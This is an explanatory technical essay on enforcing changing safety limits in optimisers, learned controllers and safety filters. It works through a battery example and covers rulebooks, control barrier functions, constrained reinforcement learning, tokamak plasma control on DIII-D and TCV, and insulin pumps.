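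The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, accepts this weakness deliberately. Its *PRS Report* (2026) describes a maximum shadow price for each limit on its transmission network. The dispatch software, which decides how much each power station generates, leaves an overload in place if relieving one more megawatt of it would cost more than this maximum. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024) adds that these maximums directly determine market prices when a limit is violated, so they also protect customers from unlimited prices.

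Machine-learning engineers often use another kind of penalty, which applies to all use and not only to the excess. For the battery, this would be a surcharge on every megawatt-hour. If the surcharge is below 60 euros, the total is 1,000 kW, and if it is above, the total is 400 kW. At exactly 60 euros, every amount of trading earns the same, so the optimiser has no reason to choose 500 kW.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which even the exact shadow price fails. The task is to minimise the cosine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping its sine at or below 0.5. The right answer is 30 degrees, but no penalty coefficient produces it. With any coefficient below 1, the optimiser chooses 90 degrees, where the sine is twice the limit. With any coefficient above 1, it chooses 0 degrees, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible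 cosine.

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one of their experiments, which required a neural network to work with at least half of its connections removed, they needed seven complete runs to find an acceptable coefficient. A method that works with the limit itself can need only one, because it can raise the penalty during the run while the limit is violated and lower it while there is room to spare. On the battery, the simplest version of this method would swing between 1,000 and 400 kW as the surcharge moved above and below 60 euros, so it would need damping. It also breaks the limit while it is still adjusting, which matters more on a hot battery than in training.

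Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make it easy to weaken a requirement without anybody noticing. An inspector can see and question a decision to raise the battery's limit from 500 to 600 kW, but lowering a penalty coefficient from 100 to 50 has a similar effect and looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for preferences that are negotiable, which for the battery might include limiting slow wear of the cells.

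### Rankings and rulebooks

When an optimiser ranks safety rules above income, no amount of income can justify breaking a safety rule. The optimiser first finds the plans that do best on the top rule, then chooses among them by the second rule, and so on. Applied strictly, a ranking can be useless. If the top rule is to warm the cells as little as possible, the optimiser always chooses zero power, and income never affects the plan.

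The rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, describes solve this problem with thresholds. Each rule has a way to measure its risk, such as the average, the worst case or CVaR, and an acceptable level. Only the excess counts:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans at or below the threshold are equally good under that rule, so the choice between them depends on the next rule. If the battery's top rule has a threshold of 500 kW, plans for 300 kW and 500 kW are equally acceptable, and the optimiser picks the one that earns more. Rules may also have equal rank, or no ranking between them at all, as with damage to property and harm to animals. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one.

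The paper's main example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car's top priority is avoiding pedestrians, followed by staying in lane, then traffic flow and comfort. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps into the road and is hit. If it brakes gently, any impact would be slower, but the chance rises to 1 in 100 because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. Braking hard to a stop or swerving one metre out of its lane would avoid a collision.

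A ranking makes the priorities explicit, but much of the decision still depends on how the designer measures risk and sets the thresholds. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision is acceptable, the car should keep its speed. If it isn't, the car should stop or swerve, depending on how far it may leave its lane. If the designer looks only at the worst case and accepts an impact at the lower speed but not at the higher one, the car should brake gently, even though this makes a collision ten times more likely.

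It also protects only against dangers that a rule covers. The four rules in the example measure the swerve by how far the car leaves its lane. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

Finding the best plan under a rulebook can take a lot of computation. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. In a simulated highway merge, the rules, from most to least important, were to avoid a crash, not force the car behind to brake hard, keep a proper distance, and keep the ride comfortable. The starting plan made the car behind brake too hard, but within 22 milliseconds the algorithm had found a plan that fell short only on comfort.

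That time excludes about 370 risk evaluations per run, each of which simulated the other drivers in 200 scenarios. The reported gap is correct only if the simulated risks are exact and the estimates of how quickly the risk can change from one plan to the next are right.

### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which is a measure of the distance to danger together with a rule for how fast that distance may shrink. For the battery, the distance *h* could be 55 °C minus the cell temperature. The rule is:

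rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

The constant α sets how fast the filter lets the cells approach the 55 °C limit. If α is 0.1 per minute, the cells may warm by at most 0.5 degrees a minute at 50 °C, but only 0.1 degrees a minute at 54 °C. Because the allowed rate falls as they near the limit, in theory they never cross it. If 1,000 kW warms the cells by one degree a minute and there is no cooling, this rule gives the same power limits as the straight line: 500 kW at 50 °C and 100 kW at 54 °C. At a constant 500 kW, the cells would warm from 50 °C to 55 °C in 10 minutes. Under the barrier rule, the power falls as they warm, so after 10 minutes they are at about 53 °C and drawing less than 200 kW.

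*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows the effect on a simple simulated object that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden ellipse. The filtered paths went around the ellipse, while an unfiltered path from one of the same starting points entered it. But the filter could push the object as hard as necessary, which real motors can't do.

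According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, the guarantee holds only if the system starts in a safe state, a permitted command exists, and the designer allows for disturbances and errors in the estimates. The barrier must also suit how the system responds to commands. If the battery's heat takes four minutes to reach the thermometer, cutting the power does not slow the measured warming at once, and the simple rule above can act too late. The designer would then need a barrier that accounts for the delay.

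Even a valid filter can be wasteful. For the battery, the smallest change to the requests cuts each program's power by 250 kW, which leaves only 150 kW for the cars. Income is then 43.50 euros an hour instead of 66, although the total power is the same. To cut trading more than charging, the filter would need the programs' own data, such as prices, so a filter usually works better as a backup to self-restriction.

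### When no action is permitted

A new limit can leave a program with no permitted action, which engineers call infeasibility. Suppose the programs can reduce their total power by at most 100 kW a minute, because customers need time to switch to other supplies. They are running at 1,000 kW when a limit of 500 kW arrives. They can get no lower than 900 kW in the next minute, so every plan exceeds the limit.

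Limits can also conflict. If a contract requires at least 300 kW for trading and parked ambulances need at least 300 kW, the programs can meet either requirement under a 500 kW limit but not both. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) records such conflicts separately from failures that more time would solve. This is useful because somebody has to resolve a conflict by deciding which requirement to relax.

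A program may also stop calculating too early and report that it found no solution when one exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of whether any permitted command exists, for filters with one safety condition and a fixed range for each input. The method finishes in a known number of steps and separates proven infeasibility from cases that rounding errors leave unresolved. Without such a test, a battery might trip because of a software problem even though a safe plan was available.

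The best remedy for a sudden limit is to announce it earlier. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) calculates how much notice a system needs. Its method starts with a loose limit that the system already satisfies and tightens it steadily to the final value. A permitted action always exists if the limit never tightens faster than the system can follow. With steady tightening, the minimum time is the initial excess over the final limit divided by the rate at which the system can always reduce it. For the battery, that is 500 kW divided by 100 kW a minute, or five minutes.

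Five minutes would be enough if the limit stayed at 500 kW, but the cells keep warming while the programs reduce their power. If 1,000 kW warms them by one degree a minute, they reach almost 54 °C in that time, and the limit is then only 125 kW. The programs have to keep cutting, and the cells reach 55 °C just as the power reaches zero, so a warning at 50 °C and full power leaves no margin. If the programs instead follow the straight line from 45 °C onwards, the limit never falls by more than 100 kW a minute, and they can always keep up.

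The safety controller could also restrict how fast it changes the limit, so that the programs can always meet it. In *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) work out which changes keep a barrier valid, so designers don't have to build a new one for every new limit. Their later method, in *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances* (2025), covers more kinds of moving limit, and designers need to know only roughly how the limit will change. But if a cooling pump fails and the cells warm by three degrees a minute, a signal that changes slowly enough for the programs to follow comfortably may be too slow to protect the battery.

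When the limits can't all hold, the program can relax some of them. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) lets a controller exceed its output limits by an amount it calculates, so the problem always has a solution. Controllers usually apply a heavy penalty to that amount. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that this method restores a solution only in the hope that the system will satisfy the original condition again later. Deciding in advance which limits may be relaxed, as in a rulebook, is safer. The battery's controller might break its trading contract first, then delay the ambulances, but never relax the temperature limit.

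Another remedy is to keep a fallback plan ready. Controllers that use model predictive control plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and plan again. If the new calculation fails, they can continue with the rest of the old plan. *Certificate-Carrying Distributed Model Predictive Control on Product Manifolds with SO(3)* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that such a plan remains permitted at every step for a group of cooperating controllers. The plan must end in a state the system can safely maintain, and such states are very hard to calculate for complicated machines. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), the filter avoids this problem because zero input always satisfies all three of its safety conditions.

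A fallback plan is of little use if it assumes a limit that has since changed. For example, a plan made at 50 °C to hold 500 kW for the next ten minutes becomes forbidden as soon as the cells warm further. The battery's fallback should therefore be to reduce the power to zero as fast as the programs can, and the safety controller should check every minute that this would still keep the cells from going above 55 °C. If the battery is at full power when the cells are at 51 °C, they would still peak at 56 °C, so the breaker has to open.

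## Whether a learned policy obeys a limit that changes while it runs

The battery's programs re-solve their problem every minute, so they can use a new limit at once. Engineers instead train many newer controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for good results. Training adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that turn its measurements into actions, to earn as much reward as possible. The result, called a learned policy, need not contain the limit as a separate number.

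Suppose the trading company trains such a policy on a simulated battery with a fixed limit of 1,000 kW. The policy's inputs are the price, the time and the battery's charge. If the safety controller sends "at most 500 kW", the policy has no input for the message and goes on requesting 600 kW. The company could add the cell temperature as an input, and the policy might then learn to draw less from warm cells. But if the safety controller set a lower limit because a cooling pump had failed, the policy would still follow the rule that applied in training.

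Researchers have tried several ways around this, almost all of them only in simulation. The exception is a set of flights with small drones.

### How training builds in the limit

The standard way to state the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the policy receives the current state, chooses an action, and gets a reward and a cost. The cost measures unsafe behaviour, for example one unit for every minute above the power limit. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The task is to:

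maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the budget, the amount of cost that the designers accept. Lagrangian methods enforce it with a self-adjusting penalty, λ. The policy learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each batch of trial runs the method updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − *d*))

The constant η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. With a budget of 10 minutes a day and η at 0.1, a policy that exceeds the limit for 30 minutes a day raises λ by 2 euros per minute of violation. If violations later fall to 5 minutes a day, λ drops by 0.5 euros per minute. The final penalty suits only this budget, and its effect is already built into the trained weights. According to *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026), policies trained this way need complete retraining when the budget changes.

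### What an average budget permits

A policy that keeps to the limit on nine days and exceeds it for 100 minutes on the tenth averages 10 minutes a day, so it meets the budget. Even 10 minutes in one stretch may be too long, because the cells heat from 50 °C to 55 °C in five minutes at full power without cooling. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object to average budgets for this reason in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*. A car, for example, has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because even a brief lapse can cause a collision.

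A budget of zero, the obvious answer, makes Lagrangian training unstable, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. The cost can't be negative, so with a zero budget λ can rise but never fall. As λ grows, each violation causes a larger change to the weights, and training may end with a poor policy or none that works.

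### Giving the policy the limit as an input

The most direct remedy is to vary the limit during training and give the policy its current value along with the other measurements. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that this extra input is not enough by itself. They collected training data with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested policies at 13 limits from 10 to 70. Simulated robots had to run between two boundaries or move in a circle without leaving a safe area. When they simply added the limit to the inputs of a standard Lagrangian method, the resulting policy's cost exceeded the ten limits not used in training by 6.3 to 15.0 on average, depending on the task.

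The paper's method reduced this excess to between 0.3 and 3.3 units. It first learns to predict reward and cost for budgets it has no data on, by separating the effect of the budget from the effect of the state and action. It then uses these predictions to work out the best permitted behaviour for many budgets, and trains one policy to imitate all of it. Blending two policies trained for fixed budgets was safer than this method on one task with a four-legged robot, but exceeded the budgets by 60 units on a task with a drone.

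Real equipment often has several limits that change together. Ni and colleagues trained policies on recorded runs, using as inputs a target reward and the remaining budget for each limit, which falls as the policy uses it up. A target that is too high can push the policy over its limits, so a separate network for each limit estimates how much reward is realistic under it. Another network weighs these estimates and combines them into one target. A tighter limit can therefore lower the policy's target as well as restrict its actions.

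On ten simulated tasks with two or three limits each, Ni and colleagues' policy kept the average cost within every limit. An earlier method, adapted to handle several limits, exceeded at least one on nine of the ten tasks. Ni and colleagues also tested combinations of limits increasingly unlike those in the training data, on a task where a drone had to avoid collisions and fly neither too fast nor too slowly. Their policy kept all three average costs within the limits, while the other methods' violations grew.

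*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to agents that adapt to new tasks without changing their weights. Users set the budget when they run the agent, although choosing a sensible one may take expert knowledge.

These experiments are encouraging, but a different limit at the start of a run is easier to handle than one that changes during the run. A policy that starts with a 500 kW limit can avoid selling more than that. If it is already running at 1,000 kW when the limit arrives, it also has to get down to 500 kW, and it may not have been trained to do this. Engineers who want a policy to obey a live signal should therefore change the limit during training runs too.

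### Giving it the penalty instead

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use λ as the input and keep updating it after training. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region between them. No fixed set of penalties produces this behaviour, but if the penalty for neglecting a region grows while the robot is away, the robot eventually goes back.

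This method uses the limit only to update λ, so in principle a new limit needs no retraining. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Suppose the battery's surcharge starts at zero and rises by 10 euros per megawatt-hour each minute while the programs draw 1,000 kW under a 500 kW limit. The programs stop trading only when the surcharge reaches 60 euros, after six minutes, which is long enough to overheat cells that started at 50 °C. If the surcharge then falls by 2 euros a minute while they draw 400 kW, they will alternate between one minute at 1,000 kW and five at 400 kW. Their draw then averages 500 kW but exceeds the limit a sixth of the time.

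*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same delay and overshoot during training. It adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the current violation and acts immediately.

### A filter after the policy

Designers can also leave the policy as it is and check each action before it takes effect. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a budget for a whole run into a limit for each step:

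permitted cost = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × *g*

The factor *g* is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changes quickly. If the policy's action would incur a higher cost than the formula permits, the filter replaces it with a safer one. With a budget of 60 for 60 steps and *g* at 1, the car may incur a cost of up to 1 per step. If it has used 45 units by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.5 per step.

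In four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy compared it only with the unfiltered policy, so a simpler filter with a fixed threshold might have done nearly as well. The guarantee requires an accurate cost estimate and a safe alternative at every step.

The formula also has the weakness that unused cost carries over to later steps. If the car incurs no cost in the first half, the permitted cost doubles to 2 per step, and by the last step the car could incur all the remaining permitted cost at once, unless *g* prevents it. This would be wrong for a battery, because a cool morning does not make cells at 54 °C any safer in the afternoon. A battery's filter should use the current temperature limit, whatever happened earlier in the day.

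*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) also tightens the limit when conditions are likely to change faster than the policy can adapt. This helps only if the system predicts the change correctly.

A filter works better if the policy has trained with it. In the driving system from *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an upper policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and passes it to a lower policy that steers and accelerates. If the manoeuvre's risk exceeds a threshold, the system replaces it with the best one below the threshold, or the least risky one if none qualifies. Both policies then learn from the corrected actions. The researchers increase the weight of the risk estimate gradually during training so that the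 policies don't get stuck early in overly cautious behaviour.

Lin and colleagues go further and train an emergency controller alongside the regular one. The emergency controller learns to keep the system safe even if the regular controller takes the worst possible action. The regular controller then learns to perform well while the system stays safe. The method assumes that some emergency policy can meet the safety requirement. They tested it on a small grid world and a simulated car.

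### Searching only when the risk is high

A filter that swaps in a fixed fallback action may stop a robot that could have gone around the obstacle. Searching for a better action at every step avoids this, but takes a lot of computing time. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) starts a search only when it predicts danger. The robot plans from camera images, and a separate network, the world model, predicts what will happen if the robot carries out the plan. A small risk estimator checks this prediction for danger. If it finds none, the robot follows the original plan. Otherwise, the system runs the same check on 385 alternatives and picks the one closest to the original among those that pass.

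If "closest" means the smallest change to the command, a robot heading straight for a wall will often stop. Deng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in speed, which makes moving along the wall a better choice than stopping. In a test that varied only the final choice of plan, this reduced unnecessary stops from about 2.1 to 0.7 per run in mazes that were not in the training data.

| Simulated task | Runs with a violation, policy alone (%) | With triggered search (%) | Safe arrivals, policy alone (%) | With triggered search (%) |
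|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 21.5 | 2.3 | 75.5 | 88.2 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 84.5 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 50.2 |
| Unseen mazes | 50.0 | 8.6 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| Moving a cube | 2.3 | 1.1 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 16.5 | 15.4 | 75.6 | 75.7 |

The method hardly helped on the block-pushing task, where the robot has to touch some objects and avoid others. On the arm task, another method that switches to a separate recovery controller had fewer violations (22%) and about as many safe arrivals.

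Triggered search took 18% to 70% less controller time than searching at every step, and the robots' actions were identical in 1,968 paired runs. The identical actions follow from the design, because searching at every step would also return the original plan whenever that plan passed the check. But neither version can correct a danger that the estimator misses. In separate tests, the estimator caught 79% to 96% of dangerous plans.

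The alarm threshold is set outside the policy's weights, so a safety controller could lower it as the danger grows without retraining anything. Deng and colleagues kept it fixed, which they call a weakness for tasks like pushing the block.

### Learners that warn each other

When several learned policies share equipment, which actions are safe for one policy can depend on what the others are about to do. In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), each agent estimates the chance that it will incur a high cost within the next eight steps. If the chance is above a threshold, the agent writes a short message on a shared board. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned code for its intentions, a signal for whether it will give way, and the estimated chance of a hazard. Each of the other agents reads up to three messages, from the agents whose states are most similar to its own,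 and uses them as extra inputs. The threshold adjusts so that agents write about 5% of the time.

On four tasks in which several agents jointly controlled a running robot, the best policies that met the cost budget earned about 7% more reward than those of a standard Lagrangian method. The messages seem to explain the gain, because without the board, the reward fell to about the level of the standard method on the two tasks that Patel and Truong examined. But on one of these tasks, agents that wrote messages at every step earned less than agents without a board. When the researchers stopped training the hazard estimate, the reward on that task fell by more than half and the cost exceeded the budget.

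The agents were much less safe early in training. The budget was 25, but Patel and Truong report an average peak cost of 231 in one table and peaks of 126 to 154 for the same tasks in another. In both tables, the peaks were at least five times the budget, while the standard method peaked at 4 or less. Patel and Truong relaxed the limit early so that the agents would explore more. Relaxing it may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a hot battery. On two harder navigation tasks, no method met the budget by the end of training.

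The agents in Co2PO also have to learn what the messages mean, and an engineer can't check a learned code as easily as a limit such as "at most 500 kW". In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) avoid this by having the agents share only their measured states. Each agent has its own filter, based on a control barrier function, and must act without knowing what the others will do next. The filter can assume that the others will take the worst possible actions. If that assumption leaves no permitted action, the filter can keep the agent close to a policy already known to be safe.

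If the battery's limit is 500 kW, the trading program could assume that the cars will draw their full 400 kW and limit itself to 100 kW. This doesn't work if the limit is 300 kW, because the cars alone might exceed it. If both programs have a safe plan of 100 kW each, they can instead split the remaining 100 kW evenly and draw up to 150 kW each. The more programs share the battery, the less each may depart from its safe plan. In the actual method, the guarantee is a probability that falls as the period gets longer, and Lederer and colleagues tested the method only numerically.

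### Choosing a goal that is safe enough

Zhang and colleagues' method, Def-MARL, comes closest to a program that lowers its own goal when danger rises. Each robot's policy has an extra input, *z*, which sets how poor the robot's performance may be, so a larger *z* means a more modest goal. During training, the researchers vary *z*, and the policy learns to reduce either its worst safety violation or the amount by which its performance falls short of the goal, whichever is larger. If *z* is large enough, the policy learns to reduce only the safety violation.

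After training, each robot looks for the most ambitious goal for which another network predicts no violation. A battery program that worked this way would give up only as much income as safety required. But unlike the battery's programs, the robots estimate the danger themselves, and their safety rule stays the same as in training.

The network's predictions can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues add a safety margin. In one simulated task, 93.4% of the robots stayed safe without the margin. With the largest margin, all of them stayed safe but performed somewhat worse. Policies trained with 8 robots also kept 99.5% of robots safe in a group of 512. That is close to the aim of no violations, but two or three robots still broke the safety rule in a typical run.

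The researchers then flew three real drones through a narrow corridor from 16 starting positions. With Def-MARL, the drones reached all their goals safely every time. When each drone used its own model predictive controller, 62.5% of flights succeeded, and the drones sometimes came too close to each other. A central controller that planned for all three never succeeded, because it sent only the nearest drone towards the goals.

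## Three tested systems: fusion plasmas, insulin pumps and AI data centres

Engineers have also tried risk-dependent targets on working equipment. Controllers on fusion machines change the plasma's target shape or heating when the plasma nears instability. Some insulin pumps stop or reduce the dose when they predict dangerously low blood sugar, and software in AI data centres has slowed computing jobs to reduce strain on the electricity grid.

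### Holding a plasma just below its limit

DIII-D is a tokamak in San Diego that General Atomics runs for the US Department of Energy. Its plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, reaches high temperatures more efficiently when magnets stretch it vertically. But a plasma stretched too far becomes unstable and drifts up or down until it touches the wall. According to General Atomics' *DIII-D Researchers Use Machine Learning to Steer Fusion Plasmas Near Operational Limits*, the traditional solution is to shut the plasma down moments before it becomes unstable, which would not suit a power plant.

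Physicists measure this danger by its growth rate, which is how fast a small vertical movement would grow if the magnets stopped correcting it. At 800 per second, the movement would double in less than a millisecond and grow about 3,000-fold in ten milliseconds. Above a certain growth rate, the magnets can't correct the movement fast enough.

Barr, Humphreys and colleagues (2022), in *Proximity-to-Instability Control and Cross-Machine VDE Stability Metrics on DIII-D and KSTAR*, describe a Proximity Controller that estimates the growth rate while the plasma is running. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the controller lowers the target for vertical stretching and changes the target distance between the plasma and the inner wall. Otherwise, it leaves the programmed targets alone. It sends both targets to the shape controller, a separate program that adjusts the magnets. Because the targets themselves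 have changed, the shape controller should not work against the correction, as it might under an override.

The same design can handle several dangers at once. Each danger has its own threshold and its own rule for changing targets. The Proximity Controller adds these changes together, giving more weight to the more important dangers.

To test the controller, the researchers programmed the plasma to stretch further and further until it should have become uncontrollable. This happened without the Proximity Controller, but when the controller was on, the growth rate stayed at 800 per second for more than three seconds, even though the plasma was still programmed to stretch further. In some shots (single runs of the machine), the researchers switched the controller off partway through, and the plasma then became unstable. This is good evidence that the controller had been preventing the instability.

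However, the threshold has to be set correctly. Barr, Du and colleagues (2021) tried thresholds of 600, 800 and 1,000 per second in *Development and Experimental Qualification of Novel Disruption Prevention Techniques on DIII-D*. At 1,000, the controller intervened too late and the plasma was lost. A threshold of 600 is safer, but it allows less of the stretching that makes the plasma efficient.

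Emergency shutdowns, the alternative to early intervention, are unreliable on DIII-D. Barr, Sammuli and colleagues (2021) report on fast shutdowns after a severe magnetic disturbance. The aim was to lower the plasma's current to a level that would be acceptable, after scaling, on ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France. Just over half of the shutdowns succeeded with an improved method that lets the plasma rest against the wall. With the usual plasma shape, most ended in a disruption while the current was still more than two and a half times too high.

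Barr (2020) therefore proposed that continuous adjustment should prevent at least 99% of disruptions. Of 10,000 potential disruptions, fewer than 90 would then need a temporary move to lower performance, fewer than 9 would need an emergency shutdown, and at most one would need the last-resort system that limits the damage. These are goals for future machines, and far too few experiments have been done to test them.

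### When less power is more dangerous

The Proximity Controller can also impose a minimum level of heating. A well-heated plasma can enter a state called H-mode, in which it keeps its heat much better. If the heating drops too far, the plasma falls back into the ordinary state, and the sudden change disturbs the other controllers.

On DIII-D, a pressure controller adjusts the heating to reach a target pressure. The researchers set the target so low that the controller would have cut the heating until the plasma left H-mode. The Proximity Controller prevented this by raising the pressure controller's lower limit on heating power, without changing its target pressure.

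Barr, Humphreys and colleagues' slides for the same talk (2022) describe two ways to trigger this response. One sets a minimum heating power equal to the power the plasma radiates plus a fixed margin. The other uses a machine-learning model to predict, from the last 20 milliseconds of data, whether the plasma will still be in H-mode one millisecond later. Both kept the plasma in H-mode in the tests.

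A battery can also have a minimum safe power draw. If a battery powers its own cooling pumps, a risk signal that makes every program use as little power as possible could stop the pumps and make the cells hotter. The signal therefore has to specify which quantity should change and in which direction.

The same slides also report a less successful attempt to prevent tearing modes, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and may lead to a disruption. The researchers adjusted the plasma's shape to try to change how current was distributed in it, but the shape had only a limited effect in the plasmas they tested. Even a good warning does little if the target it changes has almost no influence on the danger.

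### Moving the heating to where the risk is

Later DIII-D experiments used the heating instead. The machine has several microwave sources, which normally drive an electric current outside the centre of the plasma to improve its performance. They can also be aimed at the layer where the most dangerous tearing modes start, to stabilise it. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues point out in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that aiming some of ITER's sources at this layer all the time would use more heating power than necessary.

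The controller moves the heating sources one at a time as the risk rises. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first source switches to the vulnerable layer when the predicted probability of a tearing mode exceeds 10%, the second when it exceeds 20%, and so on in steps of 10 percentage points. A filter smooths the prediction so that one bad reading doesn't redirect the heating. The controller runs in a framework called PACMAN, which sends no command if the controller's input is faulty.

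The predictions come from a survival model, which estimates the risk of a tearing mode over a chosen time horizon. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained it on 6,050 earlier shots, 1,476 of which had tearing modes. In tests on past data, it predicted most tearing modes more than half a second ahead. Redirecting the heating and affecting the plasma takes about 0.2 seconds, so there is usually enough time to respond.

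The researchers then ran 11 shots. In the first, which ran without control, a tearing mode began after 2.7 seconds, and the model predicted it at least 0.4 seconds in advance. The last three shots started from the same unstable conditions, but the controller redirected the heating, and the researchers report that all three stayed free of tearing modes. In two other shots, the model failed because a different kind of instability set off the tearing mode, and the model had no measurements that could reveal that instability.

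The 82% success rate (9 of 11) applies to the predictions. Only three shots tested whether the control works. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) later used a program that finds patterns in plasma measurements, and the program flagged renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds in the last of these shots. The control may have suppressed the tearing only temporarily.

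Preventing a tearing mode can also improve performance, because a tearing mode lets heat escape. In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues changed only the aim of the microwave sources and maintained a higher pressure than in the uncontrolled shot. The sources spent less time on their performance task, but the plasma still performed better overall.

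The same summary describes a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusts the plasma's shape and its main heating beams. The policy kept the predicted instability below a threshold of 0.5 and reached a higher pressure than a stable comparison shot. But the researchers built this threshold into the training and trained several policies to get different levels of caution, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned policy can follow a limit that changes during a shot.

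DIII-D's microwave sources can also follow a new target quickly. In an experiment from *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (2026), a controller took about 0.12 seconds to redistribute five microwave sources to match a requested heating pattern. The researchers then requested a more complicated pattern, and one source happened to fail at the same moment. The controller soon found a good arrangement for the remaining four.

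Researchers are also preparing the method for larger machines. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) sets up 24 simulated cases for a power-plant design, some with damaged sensors or weaker magnets. The target growth rate in these cases is only 5 per second, so a controller that works on DIII-D would need quite different settings.

### Two disruptions on TCV

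TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, uses a more centralised supervisor, described in *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020). Each abnormal event is given one of five danger levels, from none to extreme. A table for that event converts the level into one of five reactions, from no action to limiting the damage of a disruption. The supervisor combines the reactions to all current events and picks a scenario, such as normal, recovery, backup or soft shutdown. Each scenario is a list of tasks with targets and priorities. Another program divides the heating and other equipment among the tasks.

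A mild type of tearing mode only reduces the number of fusion reactions, so the strongest response to it is recovery. A more dangerous type can trigger disruptions and may call for any response. In the backup scenario, the pressure controller gets a new target while another controller works on the tearing mode, and neither has to assess the danger itself.

Vu and colleagues tested the supervisor by adding more and more gas to the plasma. The plasma disrupts above a certain density, so the system tracked how far the plasma was from this limit. At the first threshold, it added heating and slowed the flow of extra gas. At the second, it switched to the recovery scenario, which requested the maximum heating of 1.3 MW and held the gas flow constant. A third threshold would have started a soft shutdown, but the plasma disrupted before reaching it.

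The researchers wanted to approach the limit slowly to study it, so the disruption alone doesn't prove that the supervisor failed. But the last threshold clearly came too late for this plasma. The researchers had based the limit on earlier disruptions, and individual plasmas can deviate from that pattern. The equivalent mistake with a battery would be to order a shutdown at 54 °C when some cells can catch fire at 53 °C.

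A more recent TCV test went wrong because the gentle measures and the trip did not work together. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a system that adapts the plasma during a shot and can end the shot early in a controlled way. The system worked in simulation, but in the experiment the plasma current changed quickly, and the separate machine protection system wrongly classified this as a disruption. The protection system then disabled some hardware, which caused a real disruption.

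A battery could fail in the same way if its breaker treated any sudden drop in power as a fault. The programs might trip the breaker by cutting power promptly to meet a new limit. Engineers therefore have to test the gentle response and the trip together, even if the trip works independently.

### How a pump scales down insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into the body's cells. An insulin pump gives them a small dose all day and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a blood glucose level below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. With too little insulin, glucose rises above 180 mg/dl, which can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. A safety function that only reduces insulin therefore makes hypoglycaemia less likely but high glucose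 more likely.

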